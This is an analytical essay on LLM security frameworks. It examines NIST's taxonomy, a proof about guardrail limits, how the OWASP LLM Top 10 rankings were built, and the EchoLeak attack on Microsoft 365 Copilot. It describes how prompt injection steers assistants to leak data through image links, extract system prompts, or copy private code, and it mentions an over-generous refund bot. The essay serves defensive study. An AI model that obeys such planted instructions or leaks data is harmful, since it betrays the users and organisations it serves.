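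The 2025 index lists "misaligned outputs" (NISTAML.027) as an attack, under integrity violations, which Hamin and colleagues define for predictive systems as deliberate interference. The entry fits a model that someone has manipulated into giving bad answers, but not the over-generous refund bot, since nobody interfered with it. Safety researchers' taxonomies begin with cases like the refund bot. NIST considers such harm elsewhere, for example at its May 2026 workshop on incidents, which drew more than 400 participants.

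### The proof

The 2025 edition noted that nobody had proved the common machine-learning algorithms secure, as cryptographers can for some codes under stated conditions, but that proofs of the limits of defences had begun to appear. Vassilev soon contributed one, *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, first as a preprint (Vassilev, 2025) and then in *IEEE Security & Privacy* on 14 May 2026 (Vassilev, 2026). NIST announced it on 9 June.

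The proof has three main premises. An organisation has a policy that makes some prompts unacceptable. It enforces the policy with a checker, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. And prompts can be of any length, so there are infinitely many unacceptable ones. For example, anyone can lengthen a forbidden request by putting a harmless question about the weather in front of it, followed by "Ignore this."

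In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses a later version of the argument by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs. It runs as follows:

1. Choose a large number *n* and consider statements of the form "every program that outputs prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Such a statement means, roughly, that *x* is too irregular for anyone to compress it very far.
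2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many unacceptable prompts, so the statement must be true of infinitely many of them.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of one of these true statements. Then someone could write a program that goes through all unacceptable prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first, until the checker accepts a pair, and then outputs that prompt.
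4. This search program is short. It has a fixed part, plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down. If the fixed part is 10,000 bits and *n* is a million, the program has about 10,020 bits.
5. So a program of 10,020 bits has output a prompt that supposedly no program of a million bits or fewer can output. This is a contradiction, and the checker can never verify any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

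Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. In announcing this conclusion, NIST wrote that "no finite set of guardrails" is universally robust against adversarial prompts. Guardrails are the filters and other controls that keep a model within its policy.

The last step does not establish this conclusion. The unprovable statements are about how far a prompt can be compressed, whereas a filter only has to detect whether the prompt is forbidden. The search program in step 3 goes through the forbidden prompts one by one, which assumes some way of recognising them, and a filter could use the same method to block them. A filter that blocked every prompt would also be perfectly robust, though useless. The argument establishes that no checker can verify every truth about forbidden prompts. Vassilev would need a further step to get from there to the claim that an attacker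 can always get a forbidden prompt past the filter.

Even so, the conclusion may well be right for useful chatbots, and the paper contains a simpler reason to believe it. One of its examples is the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks", which could come from a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief. A filter given only this sentence must treat all three alike, so it will either refuse some legitimate users or help some thieves.

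*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) is about guardrails that check the programs an agent is about to run, rather than prompts. It calls a guardrail sound if it blocks every dangerous program and complete if it blocks only dangerous ones. For the kinds of danger it considers, no algorithm can be both. A guardrail can still block every dangerous program if its owner accepts that it will also block some harmless ones.

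Real models also limit prompt length, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev extends the theorem to this case. But a list of every forbidden prompt could then exist in principle, and the obstacle is its size. The 26 letters and the space alone can form about 10<sup>143</sup> strings of 100 characters, and current models accept prompts many thousands of times longer.

### What follows for lists of attacks

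A fixed list of individual forbidden prompts is always incomplete if prompts can be of any length. Proving this does not require Gödel's theorem, because adding an irrelevant sentence to the longest prompt on the list produces a prompt that should also be forbidden but is too long to be on the list. *Pandora's Toolbox* reaches the same result for a finite blacklist of programs.

The catalogues, however, list classes of attack. "Indirect prompt injection" is one entry that covers infinitely many prompts, and a finite list of such classes could in principle be complete. Neither proof rules this out. Catalogues of classes become outdated because companies release new kinds of product. ATLAS, for example, added its first techniques for large language models in 2023. Even a defender who knows a class may not recognise every attack in it. A company may have a control for every numbered entry in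 NIST's index and still be fooled by a cleverly worded review.

NIST concludes from the proof that security work should continue after a system is released. Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, that developers regularly update systems to block them, and that they prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford.

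This advice is sensible, but Vassilev's proof does not establish it. The theorem gives no method for finding a successful prompt and no estimate of how long the search would take. It also does not show that each update makes the next attack harder. Vassilev argues that updates do this, because prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one, but this is a practical argument and not part of the proof. The better reason to plan for failure is experimental and does not depend on the theorem. Vassilev cites a large public competition in which most individual attacks failed, but attackers could break nearly every agent within 10 to 100 attempts.

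Another advantage of limiting the damage is that it need not depend on recognising bad prompts. If the shop's payment system enforces the bot's $50 limit, the limit will hold however persuasive the hidden instructions are, although the shop would also need to limit the number of refunds.

Worst-case theorems can mislead attackers as well as defenders. Hamin and colleagues cite a proof that building a functionally equivalent copy of a model from its answers is computationally prohibitive, but the researchers who attacked Proofpoint's email filter needed only an approximate copy.

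## Expert votes: the first two OWASP lists for language models

When OWASP began its list of risks for language-model applications in 2023, companies were rushing to build such products and there was little record of what went wrong with them. OWASP lacked a large set of test results to rank, like the one it had for the web Top 10, so it asked practitioners what worried them and took votes. This method was quick, and it also allowed the list to include risks that don't require an attacker, which MITRE and NIST mostly leave out.

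### The first list

Steve Wilson, chief product officer at Contrast Security, started the LLM Top 10 in spring 2023. He describes the process in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book. He collected research papers and blog posts and summarised them with ChatGPT, then showed it a few entries from OWASP's web list and asked it to draft a top ten for language models in the same format. He sent the result to Jeff Williams, who had written the first web list, without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. Williams was encouraging. The first version took Wilson a weekend, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *What the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs Means for the Future*, and the OWASP Foundation approved the project in May.

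It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's draft survived, because a large group then started afresh. According to OWASP, contributors brainstormed for a month, wrote up 43 threats and cut them to ten in several rounds of voting. Wilson said in ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* that the group set itself an eight-week schedule because software teams had so little guidance.

According to OWASP (2023), the group grew from over 370 experts at version 0.5, more than 100 of them active, to nearly 500 by the final version, with over 125 active. After feedback from experts, OWASP (2023) merged two of the ten winning risks in the release candidate and gave the free place to a risk that had narrowly missed the top ten. Sub-teams of at least 12 people examined each entry. Version 1.0 came out on 1 August 2023.

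The entries appear in order of "criticality". John Sotiropoulos, a member of the core team, told Infosecurity Magazine that prompt injection came first because developers face it whatever model they use and however they use it. Insecure plugin design came seventh because it only matters to people who use plugins. By this reasoning, a high place means that many applications are exposed to a risk, not necessarily that attacks are common or do much damage.

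### The second vote

OWASP (2024) planned a longer process for the second list, with separate votes on the old entries, new proposals and the final ranking. By June 2024 there were 34 candidates, and the project's newsletter (OWASP, 2024) listed them and encouraged readers to vote.

The candidates covered much more than attacks on applications. Five concerned people using AI against others, for example with deepfakes or cloned voices. Another, "Alignment & Value Mismatch", covered responses that violate an organisation's policies and values, from profanity to bias and misinformation. This is narrower than what safety researchers call misalignment, because it concerns what a model says to customers more than the goals it pursues. In the end, neither alignment nor deepfakes got its own entry.

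After the June vote, the July newsletter, OWASP (2024), reported that prompt injection had very high priority and that agents were gaining importance. It also described a debate about system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user's message. Two candidate entries dealt with attackers extracting these instructions. The newsletter's editor suggested dividing the problem among three existing entries, but it eventually received its own entry. Such decisions affect a top ten considerably, because a risk divided among other entries disappears from the ranking even if everyone considers it serious.

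The final ballot had 12 candidates. OWASP's *V2 (2024) New Entry Submissions* (2024) lists four of them as new: retrieval-augmented generation, backdoor attacks, system prompt leakage and insecure design. Voters could choose ten, and OWASP (2024) gave them until 15 October.

A voter who picks ten of 12 candidates is only choosing two to leave out, and if everyone uses all ten picks, the average candidate gets 83% support. This kind of ballot is good enough for finding the two least popular candidates, but it is a poor way to decide whether the third risk is worse than the fourth unless voters also rank their choices. The invitation to vote doesn't mention ranking.

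OWASP dated the new list 18 November 2024 and called it the 2025 edition. In the announcement, OWASP (2024) reported that the project had over 500 experts and more than 5,500 community members, but did not report how many people voted.

### The ten risks in the 2025 edition

**Prompt injection (LLM01)** is usually carried out by an attacker, but it can also be accidental. The 2023 definition, in OWASP's *LLM01*, required an attacker, but OWASP (2024) dropped this condition. In one of its examples, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to expose applications written by AI. An applicant who has not noticed the instruction triggers it by asking a language model to improve a CV. OWASP is unsure whether any foolproof prevention exists, so its most useful advice is to give the model as little access as possible and have a person approve risky actions.

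**Sensitive information disclosure (LLM02)** occurs when a model's answers reveal personal data, trade secrets or passwords. An attacker may extract this information, but the developer can also cause a leak by training on customers' data without cleaning it, so that one user receives another's details. The remedies in OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure* include removing such data before training and limiting what data the model can access. Instructing the model not to reveal such data may help, but it may not always follow the instruction.

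**Supply chain (LLM03)** covers the models, data and code that developers take from others. An attacker may publish a doctored model under a trusted name, as the PoisonGPT researchers did in a demonstration, or take over a supplier's account. Inspecting a model's parameters does little to reveal tampering, so OWASP advises developers to use verifiable sources, check digital signatures and keep an inventory of components. The entry also includes licensing disputes and changes to a supplier's privacy terms, which involve no attack.

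**Data and model poisoning (LLM04)** requires an attacker, but the attack may not cost much. *OWASP Top 10 LLM Risks Explained*, by the security vendor Outpost24, cites researchers' estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets for as little as $60, for example by buying expired web domains. Outpost24 recommends checking where training data came from and whether it has changed since.

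**Improper output handling (LLM05)** occurs when developers pass a model's output to another program without checking it. An attacker who can influence the model can then reach that program. MathGPT, the website that ran whatever code its model wrote, is an example. OWASP recommends treating the model like any other user and validating what it sends.

**Excessive agency (LLM06)** also originates with the developer, who gives a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. For example, if an assistant only needs to read documents but the developer installs a tool that can also delete them, a malicious instruction or an ordinary model error could cause a deletion. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* recommends removing unnecessary functions, restricting the account the model uses, and requiring a person's approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends that other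 systems, rather than the model, decide whether an action is allowed.

**System prompt leakage (LLM07)** becomes dangerous when a developer has put a secret, such as a password, in the system prompt and a user gets the model to repeat it. OWASP added the entry after incidents showed that developers cannot count on these prompts staying private. Developers can avoid the danger by keeping secrets somewhere else.

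**Vector and embedding weaknesses (LLM08)** concern retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, in which an application searches a store of documents and gives the model the relevant passages along with the question. For this search, the application turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding or vector, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. An attacker may plant a misleading document in the store, which checking new documents helps to prevent. A developer may also forget to separate two customers' documents, so that an innocent question from one customer can retrieve the other's files. Access controls on the store prevent this.

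**Misinformation (LLM09)** is false model output that looks credible. Users increase the harm by trusting it too much. In one case OWASP mentions, a customer successfully sued Air Canada after its chatbot gave travellers wrong information. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* recommends giving the model verified sources through RAG and having people check important answers.

**Unbounded consumption (LLM10)** means an application lets people run its model without adequate limits. An attacker can use this to shut the service down, run up the owner's bill, or send enough queries to copy the model. Heavy use by honest customers can also be expensive. The basic remedy is to limit how much each user can consume.

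### Changes since 2023

Eight of the 2023 entries remained in some form. The labels in the table's right-hand column are judgements based on OWASP's descriptions, since the list itself does not include them.

| 2025 edition | 2023 edition | Does harm require an attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | 1. Same name | Usually |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 6. Same name | No |
| 3. Supply chain | 5. Supply chain vulnerabilities | Usually |
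| 4. Data and model poisoning | 3. Training data poisoning (renamed) | Yes |
| 5. Improper output handling | 2. Insecure output handling (renamed) | Usually |
| 6. Excessive agency | 8. Same name, expanded | No |
| 7. System prompt leakage | Added | Usually |
| 8. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Added | No |
| 9. Misinformation | 9. Overreliance (renamed) | No |
| 10. Unbounded consumption | 4. Model denial of service (renamed, expanded) | No |
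| Dropped | 7. Insecure plugin design | Usually |
| Dropped as a separate entry | 10. Model theft | Yes |

The two dropped risks remain in part under other entries. Excessive agency covers plugins, which it calls "extensions", and Trend Micro's *Securing the Future*, a vendor's guide to the list, includes model theft under unbounded consumption. A proposal to give backdoors a separate entry failed, but they appear under data and model poisoning.

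Wilson explained some of the ranking changes in Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. He said disclosure of sensitive information rose to second place because adoption had surged and applications had repeatedly exposed data by accident. Supply-chain risks had been mostly theoretical in 2023, but by late 2024 he considered the AI supply chain "a dumpster fire of epic proportions". If he was right, the 2023 voters, who ranked these risks fifth, recognised the problem before there was much evidence of it.

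### Prompt injection in practice: EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their own email, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Security found it, and Microsoft fixed it before the details became public in June 2025.

The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business, say about next year's budget, but contains instructions for Copilot. The email is the untrusted text. The employee does not have to click on anything. Some days later she asks Copilot a question about the budget, and Copilot searches her mail and files. It finds the attacker's email along with some confidential spreadsheets and puts them in the same prompt. The attacker has no access to the spreadsheets, but Copilot does, and it may follow the instructions in the email as if they came from the employee.

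The attacker still needs a way to get the data out. The instructions tell Copilot to include an image in its answer and write the confidential figures into the image's web address. When the answer appears on the employee's screen, her browser automatically requests the image. The request contains the full address, so the figures leave the company and can reach the attacker.

Microsoft could try to recognise malicious emails, but attackers can always reword them. It would be more dependable to stop the browser from loading images at addresses the model has written, which closes this route for the data even if the attacker fools the model. Microsoft could also keep mail from outside the company out of any prompt that contains confidential files. This limits the damage even if the attacker finds another way to send data out, but it makes the assistant less useful, because people often want to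 ask about mail from customers.

OWASP had described almost the same trick seven months before EchoLeak became public. In one of its scenarios for prompt injection, a user asks a model to summarise a web page, and hidden instructions on the page make the model insert an image whose link leaks the private conversation. Researchers had already published attacks of this kind. The scenario still shows that a list of known tricks can be useful to developers of a new product.

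OWASP's entry on excessive agency describes an attack in which a malicious email makes a mail-summarising assistant forward sensitive messages to the attacker. OWASP recommends giving the assistant a tool that can only read mail, restricting its account to reading, or making the user press "send". None of these would have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot only had to display an answer, not send mail. Developers who follow the advice also have to treat loading an image as a way of sending data.

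### Harm without an attacker

The LLM Top 10 has included risks other than attacks since its 2023 edition, which listed excessive agency and overreliance. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that these could sound more like psychological biases than technical vulnerabilities. Wilson replied that such threats become relevant because language models learn from human language.

OWASP fitted these risks into a format designed for attacks, sometimes awkwardly. Every entry in the 2025 edition has a section called "Example Attack Scenarios". In one scenario under misinformation, a company's medical chatbot is not accurate enough and harms patients, who successfully sue the company. OWASP adds that this requires no malicious attacker.

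Excessive agency is more relevant to misalignment. OWASP defines it as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". Its examples of causes include badly written prompts, poor models and prompt injection. They don't include a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend, but the definition is broad enough to cover one. The shop's over-generous refund bot, which had no place in ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy, therefore fits reasonably well here. The shop gave the bot too much autonomy by letting it pay refunds without review.

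A cap on total refunds limits the damage from a badly trained bot as well as it limits the damage from hidden instructions. But it does not change the bot's training, so the bot will keep approving undeserved refunds up to the cap. OWASP's approach also depends on someone knowing which permissions are excessive. If the bot's job is to grant refunds, the shop cannot remove that permission without giving up the product.

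### What the votes measured

Expert votes can draw on knowledge that isn't in any public record. Companies seldom publish their failures, but a consultant who has seen the same mistake at five clients can vote based on that experience without naming any of them. For a new type of product, such votes may be the best evidence available for a year or two.

But the voters were asked about importance, and people had various reasons for calling something important. OWASP says it added the entry on vectors and embeddings in response to requests for guidance on RAG. Wilson called it a "must-add" because RAG had become the default design for companies' applications. These are good reasons to write a guide, but they do not establish that attacks on embeddings were more frequent or more costly than misinformation, which ranked one place lower.

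The result also depends on who votes. In Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs*, an online poll of 169 people about the 2023 entries, 40% chose insecure output handling as a leading concern for the immediate future, while 13% chose prompt injection, which ranked seventh out of ten. The poll is small and its question differs from OWASP's, so it does not show that OWASP's voters were wrong. But prompt injection would probably have ranked higher if everyone had experienced it as by far the biggest risk.

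OWASP's voters were also not independent of one another or of the earlier list. Most of the candidates on the final ballot in 2024 came from the 2023 edition, which many voters had presumably read and some had helped to write. Prompt injection came first both times, but the second result is weaker confirmation than the same result from a new group of voters would have been.

To avoid relying on opinion alone, OWASP invited companies and researchers in 2024 to contribute data, which it said in its July newsletter would form the basis of the new list. It apparently did not receive enough. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the 2026 edition, which compares the vote with recorded incidents, was the first for which the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

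The lists are better evidence of where practitioners focused and, to some extent, of where companies spent money on defence. Wilson recalled that there were almost no commercial tools for securing language models when the project began, and described a healthy market for them a year and a half later. Most of the 11 founding sponsors that OWASP announced with the 2025 edition were security companies. Vendors also use the list to present their products. In its guide, Trend Micro matches its security platform to the entries and claims that the platform addresses nine of the ten, with protection against misinformation still in development.

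Misinformation is harder for a security company to deal with, because it doesn't require an intruder and a false answer can look just like a true one. It may have placed ninth partly because most of the voters worked on security. Lawyers who had seen the Air Canada case, or doctors whose patients consult chatbots, might well have ranked it higher.

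## Incident counts: the 2026 OWASP list checked against the record

For the third edition of the LLM Top 10, OWASP again asked practitioners to vote, but it also collected thousands of incidents and factored them into the ranking. The votes and the incident counts differed sharply on two risks. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, though it would not have made the list on incidents alone. Misinformation was among the most common incidents, but practitioners ranked it near the bottom.

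OWASP (2026) dates the edition 3 August, but the exact day is a little uncertain. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), an independent guide in Chinese, reports that the cover first showed 4 August and that by 12 August OWASP had changed the date in the PDF to "to be determined".

### The new ranking

Wilson told ReversingLabs that the team gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms from AI. It then built programs, called classifiers, to sort the records by risk. Only 6,639 records had enough detail to classify, so OWASP left out the other 1,075, or about 14%.

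The vote makes up three quarters of the final ranking and the incidents one quarter. The project's leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus and they did not want one noisy year of data to override it. They wanted the incidents to be able to move an entry by a tier where the gap was wide, but not to rewrite the list. OWASP's web list relies mostly on test data, but it can draw on tests of millions of applications.

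| 2026 rank | Risk | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 (as system prompt leakage) |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 |

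The changes in rank don't show how much the incident data affected the ranking, because the voters may have changed their minds too. Excessive agency, for example, would have climbed without any incident data if the voters already had it in about third place. In OWASP (2026), the press release for the list, Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgement and the incidents agree most clearly on this risk. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column from a Japanese IT company, points out that OWASP added little to the text of this entry, and concludes that a danger people had long expected had begun to appear in practice.

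Unbounded consumption rose four places, the most of any entry, although *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by the security vendor Invicti, calls excessive agency the biggest climber. OWASP rewrote the unbounded consumption entry to focus on cost, because an attacker can now trigger very expensive computation for almost nothing. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security told ReversingLabs that one request to an agent can set off dozens or hundreds of operations. An agent stuck in a loop can be just as expensive without an attacker, so Cohen recommends per-user budgets and step limits.

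Improper output handling fell five places to tenth, even though OWASP broadened the entry to include programs that automatically load links in a model's output. Data could leave the company this way in the EchoLeak attack. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool called DockSec, said the entry fell because everything above it had become more urgent. That may be true, but a real decline in the danger could produce the same fall, so the ranking alone doesn't show that developers can ignore the problem.

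System prompt leakage became hidden context exposure, which also covers company policies, descriptions of an agent's tools and anything else the model receives but the user isn't supposed to see. According to SC Media's summary, OWASP advises assuming that people can discover all of this and never relying on it alone to control what users may do.

### How far a quarter-weight can move an entry

OWASP probably didn't combine votes and incidents by averaging the ranks, though that would be the simplest method. Prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so its weighted average would be at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti reports that the vote and the incidents fully agree on it, so it most likely came second on both. Its average would then be 2, and it would have taken first place.

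OWASP therefore probably combined scores, which can reflect a large lead in the vote, or else its editors used some judgement at the end. The following scores are invented, on a scale from 0 to 100, and cover only six of the entries:

| Risk | Vote score | Incident score | Combined score (75/25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100 | 10 | 77.5 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 75 | 75 | 75 |
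| Supply chain | 65 | 40 | 58.75 |
| Hidden context exposure | 45 | 20 | 38.75 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 40 | 20 | 35 |
| Misinformation | 30 | 90 | 45 |

Misinformation would rank last of the six on the vote alone, but including incidents moves it up to fourth. No number of incidents could move it above supply chain. The vote has three times the weight of the incidents, and misinformation is 35 points behind supply chain in the vote, so it would need an incident lead of more than 105 points, but the scale only goes up to 100.

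Prompt injection stays first in this example despite having the lowest incident score of the six. With equal weights, it would score 55 and fall to third, behind sensitive information disclosure (75) and misinformation (60). OWASP's choice of weights could therefore strongly affect the top of the list, and no choice is obviously correct.

The incidents' influence also depends on how widely the scores are spread, not just on their 25% weight. Suppose voters considered everything fairly important, so that vote scores ran only from 70 to 95 while incident scores ran from 0 to 100. The vote could then separate two entries by at most 0.75 × 25 = 18.75 points, while the incidents could separate them by up to 0.25 × 100 = 25 points and would have more influence. A reader needs the underlying scores as well as the weights to know how much the incidents counted.

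### Why there are few recorded prompt injections

OWASP attributes the low count to good defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes its explanation: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the count understates a danger that companies spend a lot of money to hold off.

This is possible. Few houses burn down in a city with an excellent fire service, and closing the fire stations for that reason would be a mistake. But the same argument could justify concern about any risk that experts fear and nobody observes, so it needs independent support.

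Some of what OWASP and its members have said about injection fits poorly with the explanation that defence keeps the count low. Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injections faster than models are learning to detect them. Invicti's summary describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route, so defence can't explain a low count there. Companies also presumably work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, which practitioners ranked second in both 2025 and 2026, yet many leaks are on record.

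A better version of the argument is that defenders may be failing to stop injections but limiting the damage. If an attacker fools an assistant that can only read public documents, little harm results and nobody files a report. The incident count would then be low because of good defence, even though models were frequently being fooled.

Under-reporting could also produce a low count. In an attack like EchoLeak, the employee doesn't click on anything and may never learn that her AI assistant has sent data to a stranger. A company that does find out may have good reasons to keep quiet. Under-reporting affects every risk on the list, but probably not equally, since a customer who receives a false answer from a chatbot can see it, complain and go to court.

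The contents of vulnerability databases may matter more than either. If a company connects an ordinary chatbot to its customer files and someone tricks the chatbot into revealing them, there may be no flawed product and so no CVE record. If a thousand people exploit the same flaw, it still gets one CVE number. The GCVE listing for prompt injection has 19 vulnerabilities, so a corpus built largely from such databases would probably contain few injections even if nobody defended against them.

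Most CVEs have no known exploitation, so some of what OWASP probably counted are incidents only in a loose sense. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public dataset, also defines incidents broadly, including real breaches, disclosed vulnerabilities, attacks that researchers demonstrated, and red-team findings. It has 7,725 entries, almost the same number as OWASP's corpus, though the two may be unrelated. One entry is included for each probe in garak, NVIDIA's tool for testing language models, although a probe is a test someone could run, not an event.

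The same dataset draws on ATLAS case studies and OWASP's own incident summaries. If OWASP used a source like this, some of the evidence for its ranking would come from people who had chosen their cases with an earlier ranking in mind. That would probably favour well-known risks such as prompt injection, which makes the low count more surprising.

Classifier error is a weaker explanation unless the errors were systematic. Random errors tend to add about as many cases to a rare category as they remove, and often more. Suppose, using invented numbers again, that 300 of the 6,639 incidents were injections, and that the classifiers correctly labelled 60% of them (180) but also labelled 2% of the other 6,339 incidents (127) as injections. The total would be 307, close to the true 300, even though about four in ten of the incidents labelled as injections would be something else.

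The labels could still be systematically wrong, because prompt injection usually comes at the start of an incident and the report may concentrate on the end. A news story about a leak might put the stolen files in the headline and mention the hidden instructions much later, or not at all. A classifier that had to choose one label could then reasonably choose sensitive information disclosure over prompt injection. According to Eric, OWASP's diagram of the ten risks puts attackers' ways in on the outside, risks that amplify an attack in the middle, and the final impacts at the centre. Incident reports are likely to emphasise those final impacts.

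The 1,075 discarded records were too vague to classify, and a victim who doesn't know how an attack worked will write a vague report. If many of these records were injections, the true number of injections would be much higher.

OWASP could distinguish between most of these explanations with better data:

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong defence | Attempted, successful and harmful injections per application, at companies with strong and weak defences | Similar numbers of attempts, but much less harm at well-defended companies |
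| Under-reporting | Confidential audits of companies' own logs | Many more injections in the logs than in public, with a wider gap than for other risks |
| Database contents | Separate counts for each source | Injection ranks much higher among investigated attacks than among product flaws |
| Classifier error | A random sample that people label by hand, recording cause and result separately | Many incidents under other labels began with an injection |

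The last two tests would take fairly little work, since OWASP already has the records. Staff at the security vendor Enkrypt AI do this kind of work by hand for its *Agent Incident Registry*. They retrieve and quote the primary source for each submission and remove duplicates.

New European rules may help with under-reporting. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, reports that since 11 September manufacturers have had 24 hours to warn their national response team when attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in a product, and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. If the authorities publish totals, researchers will be able to separate exploited flaws from those that were only disclosed. But the law covers products, not how companies deploy agents, so it would miss many of the injections that the vulnerability databases also miss.

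Until someone publishes data like these, the defence effect is a plausible guess. The contents of the databases and the choice of labels could explain a low count by themselves. They would also be reasons not to trust the count, so OWASP may well be right to keep prompt injection near the top, even if its explanation is wrong.

### Why misinformation scored so high

According to Invicti, misinformation has the widest gap between vote and incidents of any entry. OWASP attributes the gap to voters underestimating what a wrong answer can now do. An agent may act on a wrong answer directly, whereas a chatbot that only talked could cause harm only if someone believed it. In Invicti's example, a coding assistant invents a security flaw and files an urgent report, and an engineer spends three hours looking for the flaw.

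The voters could also be right, because an incident count gives three wasted hours the same weight as the theft of a customer database. A risk can therefore be very common and still deserve a low rank. OWASP's web list deals with this by scoring technical impact as well as prevalence. To decide whether voters underestimate misinformation, OWASP would need to know how much harm misinformation incidents cause.

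The choice of sources could also explain much of the gap. A false statement by a chatbot is not normally a vulnerability, so most of the misinformation cases must have come from the database of AI harms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of that database's records concern misinformation and almost none of the records in the vulnerability databases do. If the harm database supplied 3,000 of the classified records, there would be about 1,500 cases of misinformation, but if it supplied 600, there would be about 300. That difference might move misinformation from the top of the count to the middle, with no change in how often it actually occurs.

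Even so, the result is a useful correction to a vote by security specialists. A database of harms can include cases with no identified threat actor, so the corpus can cover failures that ATLAS leaves out. The shop's over-generous refund bot could appear in it, probably under excessive agency. Most cases of misinformation are simpler. A chatbot that misstates an airline's refund policy is mistaken, and there is usually no reason to think it is pursuing a goal of its own.

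### Assuming that the model will be fooled

OWASP's main advice is to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when someone fools the model, and to stop trying to build a model that nobody can fool. Wilson said that when the first list came out, prompt injection seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful developers can largely avoid. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

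To prevent SQL injection, a careful developer sends the database the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo told ReversingLabs that language models have no equivalent, so defences can make a successful prompt injection less likely but not impossible.

Wilson's remedies, which Constantin summarises, largely repeat OWASP's 2025 advice on excessive agency, including read-only tools and human approval for anything hard to reverse. He also wants each request to run under the requesting user's identity and limited permissions, and a checkpoint between the model and other systems to enforce the company's rules.

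Constantin also notes that Wilson is chief AI officer at Exabeam, a security company, and suggests reading his recommendations with that in mind. But they are fairly standard security precautions, and a company can follow most of them without buying anything from Exabeam.

One of the attacks in OWASP's new text shows why a company needs several of these measures. An outsider writes instructions in a place that insiders trust, such as a support ticket or a project's issue tracker. A programmer asks her coding assistant to deal with the open issues. The assistant reads the instructions and, using the programmer's permissions, copies private code to the attacker.

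Running requests under the user's identity doesn't prevent this, because the programmer has access to a great deal. Citadelo, another security vendor, advises that an agent should never be able to do more than the person asking, but that limit is too loose here for the same reason. Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, a company that sells login software, recommends credentials that give access only to what the task needs and expire quickly. If the assistant can read only the project it is working on, the attacker gets much less. A checkpoint that blocks uploads to unknown addresses might stop the attacker from getting any data at all.

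Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, objects that companies will respond to OWASP's advice by adding more and more approval steps. An agent does something slightly different every time, so nobody can review its behaviour in advance as they would a fixed program. He prefers systems that notice failures quickly and correct themselves, and he argues that an agent needs a good deal of freedom to find and repair its own security gaps.

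He is right that people can't inspect every possible action, and an employee who has to approve 200 requests a day will soon stop reading them. But many limits work without anyone predicting what the agent will do. Hayes makes this point about permissions, which can be fixed and certain even though the model's behavior is not. An agent without payroll access can't change salaries, whatever it tries. Fast detection is a useful addition, but it can't undo the theft of a file.

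According to ReversingLabs, the project's leaders wrote in the new edition that this approach runs through all ten entries and that they can now support it with evidence. Both claims seem too strong. Eric checked the remedies for each entry and found that six come down to narrow permissions, authorisation outside the model and careful handling of its output, while poisoning partly fits. Supply-chain risks require checking where models and data come from, and excessive consumption requires quotas. A summary that contains an invented paragraph does harm as soon as somebody believes it, even if the model has no permissions or tools.

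The many incidents of excessive agency support giving models less access. The incident count can't support the claim that every model will eventually be fooled, because OWASP found so few incidents of prompt injection. Experiments provide better evidence for that claim, such as the public competition in which attackers broke nearly every agent within 100 attempts.

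## Investigations and account records: attacks seen in use

Incident counts include little detail about how each attack worked. In 2026, MITRE and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published more detailed studies. MITRE examined attacks on a single AI agent, and Anthropic reviewed the records of people it had banned for using Claude in hacking.

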